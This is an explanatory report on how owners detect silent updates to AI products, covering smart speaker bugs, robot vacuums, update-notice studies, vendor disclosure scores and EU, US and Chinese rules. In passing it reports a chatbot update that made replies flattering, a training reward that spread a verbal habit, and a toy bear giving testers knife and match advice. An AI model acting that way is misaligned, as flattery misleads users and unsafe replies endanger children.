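A bug in the Broadcast feature, which sends a spoken message to the other speakers in the house, is better documented. Android Authority's *Google is fixing a frustrating Gemini bug affecting Google Home Broadcasts* (2026) reported on 9 July that Gemini was answering these messages as if they were part of a conversation. Google acknowledged the bug and said it was working on a fix. According to ChannelNews' *Google’s Latest Gemini for Home Update Is Frustrating Users*, an update announced on 20 August covered broadcast messages, Spotify commands and lights.

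Google's acknowledgment confirms that owners who complained were describing a real fault, but not which change caused it, so the case is less informative than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Failed broadcasts were an excellent signal, because a broadcast either reaches the other rooms or it doesn't, and a family that uses the feature every evening would know after a few failures that something was wrong.

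A change in waiting time can be just as obvious. In late June 2026, owners of Google's speakers reported that their devices were taking up to a minute to respond or not responding at all. Android Authority's *There's a fix on the way for Google Home devices* (2026) reported on 1 July that Google had promised a fix. In November, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that some users were warming to the assistant, particularly since it had become noticeably faster. By contrast, in Mohanty and colleagues' experiment with portrait searches, an extra 12 seconds did not make participants think that the model had changed. They had no settled idea of how long a search should take, whereas someone who has switched on the same lamp by voice for years knows how long it takes.

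Owners can easily notice other oddities without making any comparison, such as a speaker that starts talking in a quiet room. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google is cleaning up Home’s messiest bugs* that, at the end of October, Google fixed a fault that had made Gemini complain about misunderstanding commands nobody had given.

Reports are hardest to judge when the speaker seems to control another device in the house. On Google's Nest forum, below a post by Kattukaran of Google about Gemini's arrival, one owner wrote that some smart switches had been turning on at random since the upgrade. The household had no routines or automations for them. The timing suggests that Gemini is responsible, but a fault in the switches, another app or someone else's phone could have the same effect, and no cause has been confirmed.

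Announcement dates are only a rough guide to when a particular device changed. Google (2026) publishes release notes for its home products every couple of weeks, but warns that some features take time to reach everyone. An owner whose speaker has problems on the day of an announcement may not have received the update yet.

### Where the evidence on robots and toys runs out

A moving machine can become dangerous before anyone realizes it has changed. In an early example recounted by Mohanty and colleagues, Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving driver-assistance software in September 2023, and one car then swerved toward the median at high speed until its driver intervened. Several other drivers reported similar trouble, and it was unclear what had changed. Drivers have a hand near the wheel and are supposed to be watching, whereas most people are in another room or away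 from home when their robot vacuum runs.

A robot vacuum case from 2021 shows that owners can notice faulty movement. Early that year, owners of iRobot's Roomba i7 and s9 complained that a firmware update had made their robots behave as if drunk, spinning around, bumping into furniture and failing to find their docks. iRobot acknowledged that version 3.12.8 had caused problems for a limited number of robots, and said a fix would take several weeks to reach them. This result is firmer than the one owners on Dyson's forum got, because iRobot linked the behavior to a specific version.

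The Roomba case predates the use of large AI models in home robots. Since then, no home robot maker appears to have published an account like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, with dates, the share of use affected and the results of tests before release. Conclusions about how quickly owners would notice a subtle change in such a robot therefore rest on evidence from chatbots and speakers. They probably apply best to functions that either work or fail, such as docking, and much less well to small changes in behavior, such as driving slightly closer to a sleeping cat.

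*SwitchBot Kata Friends AI Pet Review* (Davis, 2026) concerns a change that had a known date and involved no fault, the end of a 15-day free subscription trial. Davis spent two weeks with the $700 bear-like robot, which roams the house, recognizes faces and writes a diary of its day, and he calls it "totally useless" without a subscription. An owner can easily identify the end of a trial as a cause by looking up the date. Even so, Davis did not notice the setting that adds AI-generated pictures to the diary until the day before the trial ended. A parent may well miss a feature that arrives in an update, since an experienced reviewer missed one that was there from the start.

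AI toys raise a different difficulty because they may already behave dangerously on the day of purchase. In November 2025, testers from the consumer group US PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear made by FoloToy, had told them where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual subjects in detail. The bear ran on GPT-4o. FoloToy stopped selling it, then put it back on sale later that month after what the company described as a week of review and strengthened safeguards.

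The testers found the problem by holding long conversations with the bear and steering them toward risky subjects, which few parents would do. The change after purchase was the repair, and a parent who already owned the bear could not tell from its appearance whether it had received the repair or whether the repair worked.

Finding out by repeating the testers' questions would take many conversations. If 10% of long conversations used to go wrong, a tester would need 29 in a row without a problem to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 10%. The result would apply only to the version tested, so someone would have to repeat the tests if FoloToy later connected the bear to a different model.

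### What incident databases and complaint sites record

Public records of incidents could fill some of these gaps if they showed whether a product had recently changed. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects news articles and other reports and groups them by event. Its entries name the alleged developer and deployer of the AI system and the people it harmed. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incidents monitor that finds events by automatically scanning the news. Both are likely to include the software version or a recent update only if a journalist mentioned it.

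The US Consumer Product Safety Commission uses SaferProducts.gov to collect reports from the public about products that have caused harm or could do so. A published report has fields for the brand, model, serial number, date of purchase and whether the product had been modified before the incident, but no separate field for the firmware version or the date of the last update. An owner whose robot vacuum updated itself overnight would probably answer that she had not modified it.

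Most of the changes in this section, such as a chatbot becoming more flattering or a speaker no longer relaying messages, also would not usually belong on a site about physical danger. Separate legal duties to report serious incidents fall on companies, not owners.

None of the three provides a count of entries about products that changed after purchase. Searching for the word "update" would not produce one, because articles use it for news about the case itself and many owners do not know their product was updated. Someone would have to read the entries and compare each date with the maker's release history, which does not exist for silent updates.

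The list of 30 companion disruptions by Do and colleagues shows what a more useful record might contain. For each event, they noted what changed and for whom, the reason given, what the company told users, and when the change was announced, took effect and, in some cases, was reversed. But to find events, they started with AI apps on Google Play, kept the 79 with at least a million downloads, and searched separately for services that had shut down. A home robot without such a popular app was unlikely to be included, so the single robot on their list is not evidence that robots rarely change in ways that upset people.

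Adding a box marked "recent update" to complaint forms would not be enough. The Matic robot vacuum gets a release about once a week, so almost every incident with it would follow a recent update, whether or not the update caused it. A version number would be more useful, provided the maker also disclosed how many robots were running each version. Suppose 90,000 robots run one version for a week and have 12 incidents, while 10,000 run a newer version and have 3. The newer version's incident rate is more than twice as high. But if both versions were equally safe, the newer one would still account for 3 or more of the 15 incidents about 18% of the time. With so few reports, owners using even a well-designed complaint site often couldn't tell a bad update from chance.

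The cases differ greatly in how much the maker disclosed:

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and by what signal | How long it took | How far the cause is confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | An update made replies more flattering | Expert testers felt something was off; users then shared absurd praise | 4 days from first rollout to start of rollback | OpenAI restored the old version; its explanation of the training is tentative |
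| Claude, 2025 | Requests went to the wrong servers; two faults affected word choice | Users saw worse answers and stray foreign characters | 30 days to correct the routing | Anthropic traced all three faults, but could not reproduce one on Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Less reasoning by default, deleted reasoning, shorter answers | Users found it less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive | 34, 15 and 4 days to reverse or fix | Anthropic found the bug and tested the instructions line by line |
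| Goblins, 2025–26 | A reward in training spread a verbal habit | Users found the model overfamiliar; a researcher noticed the words | About 4 months to retire the Nerdy style | OpenAI counted words and compared rewards |
| Gemini broadcasts, 2026 | Unknown | The speaker replied to messages it should have relayed | 6 weeks from report to an update covering broadcasts | Google acknowledged a bug |
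| Roomba, 2021 | A firmware update affected movement | Owners saw robots spin, bump into things and miss their docks | Several weeks for the promised correction | iRobot named the version |
| Kumma, 2025 | The maker added safeguards after sale | Outside testers got dangerous replies in long conversations | Back on sale the same month | The testers observed the replies directly |

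## What owners learn from update notices

Asking about recent updates on a complaint form is useful only if owners know when their devices were last updated. Researchers have studied this mostly with ordinary connected devices, such as thermostats, doorbells and voice assistants, to find out why people leave security holes unpatched. Experiments on how to tell people about a change have mostly used AI systems that the researchers built.

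### Whether people know that an update has happened

For *Smart Home Updates*, Haney and Furman (2020) interviewed 40 users of smart-home devices in a large US metropolitan area during the first half of 2019. Some could not say whether their devices received updates at all. One man did not know when his voice assistant updated, "Like ever," because it never asked or prompted him. Others assumed that getting no notices meant their devices updated automatically. They may have been right, but an owner who gets no notices can't tell whether the device is updating automatically, the maker has released nothing lately, or the maker has abandoned the product, which worried two of the interviewees.

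Haney and Furman, who work at the US standards institute NIST, do not say how many of the 40 participants were unsure. The participants were probably better informed than most owners, since 38 had a degree and 32 had installed and managed their devices themselves. However, only eight worked in engineering or IT.

Interviewees often confused updates to the phone app with updates to the device. When asked how they knew an update was available, some described the usual signs of an app update on their phone. A Matic owner who made this mistake might suspect that her robot vacuum had changed after an update to the app alone, but not after an update that changed how the robot drives.

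Owners most often learned about updates from a message in the app or on the device, before or after the installation. Several people received emails, and some had thermostats or televisions that showed the notice on their screens. Others had to open the app and look. One interviewee had some devices that sent notifications and others that updated automatically, and learned about the rest from emails or technology news.

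Most of the 40 people thought updates fixed faults or added features, and only five mentioned security in connection with them. Some said updates hardly mattered as long as the device worked. One man worried that updates might add features that threatened his privacy, and he wanted to know that he could turn them off. Seven years later, Matic made the kind of change he had in mind when it activated dormant microphones, though owners could turn the feature off.

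In April 2021 the same researchers surveyed 412 US owners, only 16% of whom had ever worked in IT, security or privacy. Haney and Furman report in *Consumer Perspectives on Loss of Support for Smart Home Devices* that 86% of those with a voice assistant agreed that updating it was important, compared with 77% for smart lighting. Indifference alone is therefore unlikely to explain why some owners don't know about updates. Haney and Furman (2023), reporting on the same survey, also found a gap between how devices updated and how people wanted them to.

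The survey also asked how people would like to hear that a maker was ending support for a device. Of the 400 who answered, 45% chose email, 31% a message in the app and 19% a letter or postcard, while 6% did not want to know. The end of support is a rare and final event, so these answers don't show that anyone wants an email about each weekly release.

Owners also look for information themselves. *Survey on Smart Home Users' Security and Privacy Perceptions and Actions* (Haney, Acar and colleagues, 2025) asked 401 US users in February 2022 where they learned about the security and privacy of their devices. Makers' websites and product packaging were among the sources they used most and among those they preferred. Packaging can't describe an update released after the purchase, and a website helps only owners who think to check it.

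### Why people expect nothing from an appliance update

Even owners who see a notice may not connect it with how the device behaves. In *Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices*, Fassl, Neumayr and colleagues (2021) first asked 52 smartphone users outside a university dining hall about their update settings. They then recruited 91 people in Germany online and showed them five update notices, one each for a phone's operating system, a phone app, a car, a dishwasher and self-lacing shoes.

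On a five-point scale, participants gave the phone's operating system an average importance of 3.7, the car 3.1, the app 2.4, the dishwasher 2.3 and the shoes 1.9. To judge importance, some thought about what the update might change, some looked for clues in the notice, and others followed a principle, such as that software updates always matter.

The first method works poorly for appliances because people can't think of anything an update might change. One participant could not imagine any advantage to updating a dishwasher, and most expected no visible change in any of the three connected products. Studying the notice could work if it contained enough information, but participants also read meaning into its design. One took the green color as a sign that the update was unimportant, and another concluded the same because it could be postponed. Only the third method carried over easily from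 phones to appliances, and the principle people applied was sometimes that updates to such devices don't matter.

This research concerned ordinary products. Fassl and colleagues expect voice assistants to be more like phones, because assistants do many things and their interface can change. A robot vacuum is probably between a dishwasher and a phone. Its owner may expect an update to fix faults, but not to make the robot respond to her voice or keep further away from the cat.

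Participants also thought updates that took a long time to install were more important. That rule would mislead the owner of a chat assistant or smart speaker, because a maker can replace the model on its servers without making anyone wait.

Fassl and colleagues suggest calling an appliance update "maintenance" if it makes no visible change and can't cause data loss. That would spare people pointless worry about new features, but it would be risky for AI products. If OpenAI had used that label for the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, users would have had less reason to look for a difference.

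Automatic installation may also make people less practiced at thinking about updates. In the online survey, 87% of participants had automatic app updates switched on. Only people who preferred manual updates said they would wait to hear about other users' experiences. When updates are automatic, nothing prompts an owner to ask around first, so she is likely to read about other users' problems only after she has had problems herself.

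### Being told that the AI has a new model

A notice can also change how much people trust an AI, whatever the update does. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people identify shapes or animals with help from a simulated AI. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a circle or a cat. Others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes the researchers invented. Nobody told participants the right answers, so they could spot the AI's mistakes only on the familiar pictures.

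The AI was right on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, some participants read an apology from the AI, a denial of blame, a promise to do better or a statement that its model had been upgraded. The rest saw no message.

Participants' trust in the AI fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale over the ten pictures on which it performed poorly. By the end, people who had read a one-sentence message about an upgrade to a new model trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than those who had seen no message, and more than participants had trusted it before it started making mistakes. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the additional trust came from the message.

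However, this message acknowledged that the AI had lost people's trust and ended with the hope that they could trust it again, so it was not a neutral notice. A six-second pause also made the upgrade seem more real, and the AI improved at that point. Pareek and colleagues did not test such a message with an update that changes nothing or makes the AI worse. They measured trust, not whether anyone noticed the change in accuracy.

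Participants sensibly used the answers they could check to judge those they could not. The odds that they accepted the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. After an update, an owner could likewise ask her assistant a few questions she knows the answers to. This works only if the update affected easy and hard questions alike, which is far from certain, since retraining often caused new errors on individual cases in Bansal and colleagues' models.

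A notice may also come with an explanation of how the AI reaches its answers. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports Wang and Yin's (2023) finding that a change in an AI's explanations after an update affects how accurate and consistent people think it is. An owner could therefore form a new opinion of the answers even if only the explanations had changed.

### Watching the old and new versions side by side

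Solomon and colleagues tested whether people without expert knowledge can judge an update by watching the AI before and after. Their AI was a simple agent that moved around a grid. It scored points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and wasted steps. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. Software then replaced it with whichever of several ready-made agents best matched the corrections so far.

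The 280 participants knew the scoring rules. One group received only a text notice that the agent had changed. Everyone else saw the old and new agents play side by side, learned that updates could make the agent worse, and chose which one to keep. Each comparison used either the board where the participant had given corrections, a random board, or the board where the two agents' scores differed most.

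When an update had made the agent worse on average across 18 boards, people who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the board they had corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The people in the second group were not simply careless, since they chose correctly 89.8% of the time when an update had improved the agent on the board in front of them. But the new agent had been selected because it agreed with their corrections, many of which they had made on that board, so it was likely to perform at its best there. Similarly, an owner who teaches a robot to avoid a rug and then watches it do so learns little about whether it has become worse at avoiding the stairs.

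Participants did not recognize which demonstration helped them more. Both groups were about equally satisfied, and those who watched the familiar board were more likely to say that it showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A maker that asks customers which format they like could easily choose the less useful one.

The text notice is harder to compare, because people who received it got the new agent automatically and had no choice to make. Their rate of "correct choices" therefore shows only how often updates helped, which was 65% of the time across all boards. They also ended up with weaker agents, which scored 8.1 points on average against 9.8 for people who had seen the largest difference, but part of that gap may be because they couldn't reject a bad update. A fairer test would give people the text notice and let them decide whether to go back to the old agent.

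A moving agent that has to avoid hazards is closer to a home robot than a chatbot is, but the participants' task was still much easier than an owner's because they saw both versions at once and knew exactly what counted as good behavior. To find the most revealing example for a robot vacuum, its maker would have to run both versions through many simulated homes and guess what each owner cares about. The maker would also have a reason to pick a flattering example, though showing the largest loss next to the largest gain would make that harder.

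### What each kind of notice can tell an owner

Bansal and colleagues describe what people learn about an AI as a mental model, which in its simplest form is a function

m: x → {T, F}

For each input x, the function gives T if the person trusts the AI to handle it correctly and F if she does not. An owner may trust her speaker with timers but not with foreign names. After an update, some of these entries may be wrong, and a good notice would help her find them. The formats differ in how far they can do this:

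| Format | What it can tell the owner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text note | That a new version has arrived and, if well written, which tasks it affects | Whether the described change matters in her home |
| Same task before and after | Whether the new version does this task better | Whether it has become worse at others |
| Example with the largest difference | One situation in which the versions clearly differ | How often that situation occurs in her home |
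| Switch between old and new | How the versions differ on any input she tries | Differences she does not think to look for |
| Light or sound | That an update is under way or has just finished | What the update changed |
| Version label | That the software is not the same as on an earlier date | What changed, and any change on the maker's servers |

The switch let regular users of the portrait website see how sharply the number of results had fallen. A light can reach people in the house who don't have the app, but only if they are in the room and know what it means. Its color can also mislead, as it did the participant who took green to mean "unimportant". A version label stays in place until the owner needs it, and she can compare it with what others report, as Roomba owners could after iRobot identified version 3.12.8 as faulty.

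Even a light or a version number with no further explanation can help a lot if updates are rare. In the earlier example of an owner who suspected a change in 22 of 100 weeks, only 3 of her suspicions were correct. Suppose her device receives updates in just 20 of those weeks, all 5 real changes come with an update, and a light comes on each time. Her judgment is no better, so she still catches 3 of the 5 changes and raises false alarms in 20% of the weeks without a real change. But she can now dismiss the 16 false alarms from weeks without an update. That leaves 3 correct suspicions and 3 false ones, so half of her remaining suspicions are correct, compared with 14% before.

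If the device receives an update every week, as the Matic robot vacuum nearly does, she learns nothing from the light. She needs a notice listing which releases affect how the robot behaves. The calculation also fails if the maker changes something on its servers without switching on the light, because she would then dismiss correct suspicions.

The notice may also make her quicker to suspect a change. If she reports 80% of real changes but raises a false alarm in 40% of the ordinary weeks with an update, she will have 4 correct suspicions and 6 false ones. Her sensitivity (d′) is still about 1.1, and only her criterion has changed. The offer to return to the old version may have had this effect on the companion app users De Freitas and colleagues studied.

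To separate these effects, researchers would need to announce some real updates, leave others unannounced, and announce some updates that never happen. Pareek and colleagues improved the AI for everyone, and Solomon and colleagues told everyone about each update, so neither experiment shows how often a notice makes people see a change that isn't there.

### When notices become too frequent

One objection to better notices is that people will stop reading them. Participants in Fassl and colleagues' survey considered frequent updates uninteresting and unimportant, and thought a rare one more likely to deserve their attention. The researchers therefore advise makers to send as few notices as possible. They also assume that connected devices receive fewer updates than phones, but one robot vacuum had 27 releases in about six months.

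Other surveys also suggest annoyance, though only loosely. CE Pro's *Smart Home Survey Shows Conflicting Consumer Sentiment* reports a trade survey in which too many software updates ranked as the second-biggest frustration with smart-home devices, after poor battery life. *IoT Software Updates* (Veed, Daftary and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 students, professionals and academic staff about connected devices, and 72% preferred notices that disturbed them as little as possible. But 60% said they installed updates only when a notice prompted them, so many people evidently do act on notices. Most participants were thinking of their phones rather than household devices.

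In the NIST interviews, however, Haney and Furman found no sign that smart-home users minded the interruption, a common complaint about computer updates. They think this is because people don't sit in front of a thermostat or a doorbell as they do in front of a screen. The objection may therefore apply more to chat assistants and companion apps, where a notice can appear in the middle of a conversation, than to a vacuum that updates itself in its dock.

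These studies all report what people say about notices, and none counted how many notices people ignored as the number rose. To see why that count matters, suppose that 5 of 27 releases noticeably change a robot's behavior. An owner who receives only those five notices and reads 80% of them will learn about four of the changes. If she receives all 27 and reads only 15%, she will still read about four notices, but on average fewer than one will describe a noticeable change.

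A maker that sends fewer notices has to decide which changes matter, and it can get this badly wrong, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Owners also differ in what they want to know. Some of Fassl's participants asked for detailed notices that named the affected parts of the software, while others only wanted to choose when to install the update.

A maker can avoid part of this conflict by recording changes without interrupting owners for each one. One of Veed's participants wanted updates to run at night, with a summary of the changes waiting afterwards. The maker could send such a summary only for changes it expects people to notice, and keep a dated list of all the others in the app. An owner can ignore the list until she needs it, for example when her vacuum starts getting stuck.

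## What makers disclose and what the law requires them to tell owners

A dated list of changes helps an owner only if the maker includes changes in behavior. The most systematic evidence on this comes from Abraham and Bucknall, who scored nine developers of the underlying models on what they make public after releasing a model.

### Scores for nine model providers

The Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to score the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, all of which sell programmers access to their models. It checks, for example, whether a customer can stay on one exact version, how much notice the company gives before retiring a model, and whether a safety report names the version tested. The maximum score is 37 points, or 35 for Cohere and AI21, which have no comparable chatbot.

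The average score was 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Eight of the nine companies publish release notes, but these cover new models and prices more reliably than changes in existing models' behavior. The number of companies that document such behavior changes is given as "four of nine" in words but 3/9 in the score beside them, and nothing else in the paper shows which is correct. Only two companies flag changes that matter for safety, such as stricter refusals.

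Seven of the nine companies also run a chatbot for the public, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot is currently using. A product-line label such as "GPT-5" does not identify the snapshot. Only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its changelog. So someone who suspects that her chat assistant has changed can't look up whether the company has replaced the snapshot, even in notes meant for programmers.

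A device maker that uses another company's AI model can pass on changes to owners without making any itself. DeepSeek put ten documented releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, about one every two months. A talking doll built on that name would have changed models repeatedly while its firmware number stayed the same. Google states that the automatically updated name of a Gemini model "always points to the latest stable model".

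The total score is a poor guide to what an owner can find out. Many points are for features that only programmers use, such as a setting that makes answers repeatable. Perhaps four of the 29 questions are about information that could help an owner: whether the notes cover behavior changes, safety changes and the chatbot, and whether the company names the chatbot's snapshot.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would agree. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the company may still keep good records internally. Part of Meta's interface for programmers was behind a waiting list, which limited what the researchers could check.

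The scorecard also leaves out makers of robots, speakers and companion apps unless they sell access to models. It includes only companies that had published some safety documentation, so they may be more open than the typical maker of a consumer AI device.

Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other companies' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. A customer who notes the code can later check that the same version is still running.

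### Release notes for products in the home

Matic's release notes for its robot vacuum are among the more useful ones for owners. The entries have dates and version numbers, and some describe behavior that an owner can observe, such as the vacuum staying farther away from pet waste.

Dyson described a release as bug fixes and stability improvements. That describes what the company intended, but not what the robot does differently, which is what owners whose vacuum keeps getting stuck want to know. A bug fix to obstacle detection, for example, could change which chairs the robot drives under.

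The dates in Google's notes for its home products may not match the day a particular speaker changed. An app that showed when each change reached that speaker would solve this problem.

Even a maker that writes careful release notes can leave out changes made by a supplier. Matic's robot uses Gemini to interpret voice commands, and Matic could list a change to Gemini only if it knew about the change.

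Notes would also be more useful if they named tasks the device may now do worse. Makers could find these tasks while calculating Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score.

### When the advice is to keep chatting

The companion app Replika gives users a general explanation instead of a list of changes. Its help page says a companion may seem different after an update because updates may include new conversation data. The companion has already learned a lot about its user, the page explains, so unfamiliar topics "might make it seem like it's changed". The page suggests that users keep chatting and reacting to the companion's messages. After a few conversations, it "should feel like itself once more", and if it doesn't, users can contact support.

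This explanation may be right for some updates, but it includes no date, version or description that users could use to check it. It would have been wrong for the February 2023 update, because more chatting would not have removed the new filter.

The advice also makes a change harder to investigate. Replika learns from votes and reactions, so a user who follows the advice alters the companion further and loses the chance to compare the changed version with the earlier one. If it seems normal again a week later, it may have readapted to her, or she may have got used to the new version. Saving a few typical conversations before giving feedback would at least let her compare them with later ones.

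### European contract law gives app users notice and a way out

The clearest legal duty to tell people about changes comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), on digital content and services. It covers changes beyond those needed to keep a product in line with the contract and with what a customer can reasonably expect. A company that supplies a service over time may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and if the company clearly informs the customer and charges nothing extra.

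If a change harms the owner's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also tell her what will change and when. It must do so reasonably in advance and in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change itself, whichever is later. The company doesn't have to offer this exit if it lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version remains in conformity.

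European Union member states have applied these rules through their national laws since 1 January 2022. Companies cannot avoid them with a contract clause, because consumers are not bound by an advance waiver of these rights.

The Replika update seems to be the kind of change the directive covers. Italy's order may have given Luka a valid reason to restrict the app, but Luka would still have had to inform customers. Luka did let existing users return to the earlier version, which is close to what the directive allows as an alternative to ending the contract, but not until seven weeks after the change.

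The directive is harder to apply to subtler changes. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader (2021)*, a legal article, separates discretionary changes from those that restore or maintain conformity. Only discretionary changes fall under the rules on notice and exit. A company that retrains a safety filter could call this maintenance even if users find that their companion behaves differently. The company is also the first to judge whether any harm is minor. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT more flattering to be fairly subtle, and a company that expects this would see no need to offer an exit.

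The rules also fit drift poorly, because they cover changes that a company makes at a particular time. If an assistant slowly becomes more agreeable as it stores memories, it is unclear what the company would have to announce or when the 30 days would begin.

### Robot owners have weaker rights

These rules give the owner of a robot vacuum less than the user of a companion app, because software sold as part of a physical product falls under a related law on the sale of goods, Directive 2019/771. It requires the seller to tell the buyer about updates that keep the product in conformity, including security updates, and to supply them. But it has no equivalent of the rules on notice and exit for discretionary changes. A separate subscription may fall under the digital services directive, so both laws can apply to the same robot.

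A newer European Union directive partly fills the gap. Since 27 September 2026, it has prohibited traders from withholding that a software update will make a product with digital elements work worse. The directive's introduction gives the example of a phone update that drains the battery or slows some apps, and states that companies that develop updates are expected to know about such effects. The rule covers physical products and apps, and applies to both security updates and new features. Traders also may not present an update as necessary if it only improves features.

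That expectation may be too optimistic for AI. For example, Anthropic's tests had shown no harm before it limited the length of Claude's answers in April 2026. A ban on withholding known harm does little for users when the maker finds the harm only after release. Such a ban also doesn't require notice of a change that makes a robot behave differently without making it worse.

Warnings can also do harm. In a position paper on an earlier draft, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) pointed out that many consumer devices are insecure because people fail to install updates, and that some updates prevent batteries from overheating. An owner who reads only that an update will slow her robot down might refuse it, even if it also prevents a fire. The maker could reduce this risk by stating both effects in the same notice.

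### Liability for what a product becomes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or gain new features after sale. A maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable if that behavior causes harm.

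Normally, a maker can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defense fails if the defect came from software under the maker's control, including updates and learning algorithms. If a home robot is safe when its owner buys it in 2027, but an update in 2029 makes it drive into people on the stairs, the maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe in 2027.

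The directive does not, however, require the maker to tell owners about the update. A warning would not necessarily protect the maker either, because it cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The law therefore gives makers more reason to prevent dangerous changes than to describe them.

After an injury, the owner can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a record of changes she could not see before. If the maker refuses to comply, the court should presume the product was defective. But she may receive less compensation if she negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the harm, so she needs to know which updates are available.

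These rights cover death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to other property and the loss of private data. An owner who is sad that a companion device has become less affectionate would usually have no claim. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so most robots now in homes remain under the old rules. A substantial update might bring an older robot under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied.

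### Machines, security and high-risk AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, is the law that deals most directly with moving machines that learn. But it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. That exclusion should cover nearly any robot vacuum with Wi-Fi. It is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance.

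For the machines it covers, the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, adds that the risk assessment must consider how a self-evolving machine will behave after sale. The machine must also store data each time its safety software makes a decision. These duties could help investigators after an accident. However, the regulation defines the instructions for users as information the manufacturer provides when the machine reaches the market or first enters use, not as updates about later changes.

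The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers connected products more broadly, including ordinary home devices. Manufacturers must document cybersecurity risks and the vulnerabilities they learn about. They must also notify users of available security updates and, where technically feasible, deliver them separately from updates that add or change functions. This could help an owner who wants a security fix without changing how the device navigates. But the act does not require manufacturers to explain changes in behavior unrelated to security.

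The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as certain medical and hiring tools. Most vacuums, speakers and companion apps are outside this group. Ferrario and Hatherley set out which changes to a high-risk system count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. A new intended purpose counts, as does an unplanned change that affects compliance with the act. But if a system keeps learning within limits that its provider defined, documented and had assessed in advance, the resulting changes do not count.

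This exemption makes sense for a safety assessment, since the assessor has already considered the permitted range of behavior, but it is less useful to an owner who has never seen those limits. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A maker could plan for a robot's personality to develop and have it assessed on that basis, yet the owner might still be surprised by how clingy the robot has become.

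The act's duty to inform users of high-risk systems covers users that are organizations or professionals, but not people using the systems privately at home. The act requires chatbot makers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not that the AI has changed.

The high-risk duties have also been delayed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German workplace safety standards commission KAN, reports that amendments published on 24 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The requirements for machinery will be set out only in the Machinery Regulation, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says this means fewer AI Act duties apply.

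### Companion apps in the United States and China

American laws on companion apps focus on dangers other than unannounced changes. Neither California's law nor New York's requires an operator to tell users that a companion's personality, memory or filters have changed. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. New York requires a reminder that the companion is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues.

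China's internet regulator came closer to addressing the problem in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft called for measures such as advance notice or a public statement when a provider withdraws functions. That wording would fit the removal of erotic role-play or the retirement of a model, but it fits a gradual change in tone much less well, since the provider has not withdrawn anything.

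| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must an owner be told that behavior has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| EU digital content directive | In use since 2022 | Yes, if the change is discretionary |
| EU sale of goods directive | In use since 2022 | Only about updates that keep the product in conformity |
| EU ban on hiding harmful updates | In use since 27 September 2026 | Yes, if the update will make the product work worse |
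| EU Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | No general duty, and most home appliances are exempt |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Some reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 | Only where security is concerned |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | No general duty toward private users |
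| California and New York companion laws | In force | No |

### Three triggers for disclosure

Terms such as "minor" and "substantial" leave makers a lot of room to decide what to disclose. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the AI Act's vague language about material changes with three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies if a model's test results shift beyond a set limit, its refusals change significantly or it gains a dangerous new ability. The provider then has to repeat the full safety evaluation.
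- A drift trigger applies if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from earlier ones. The provider then has to update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies if the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt or a filter. The provider has to log the change publicly within a fixed time.

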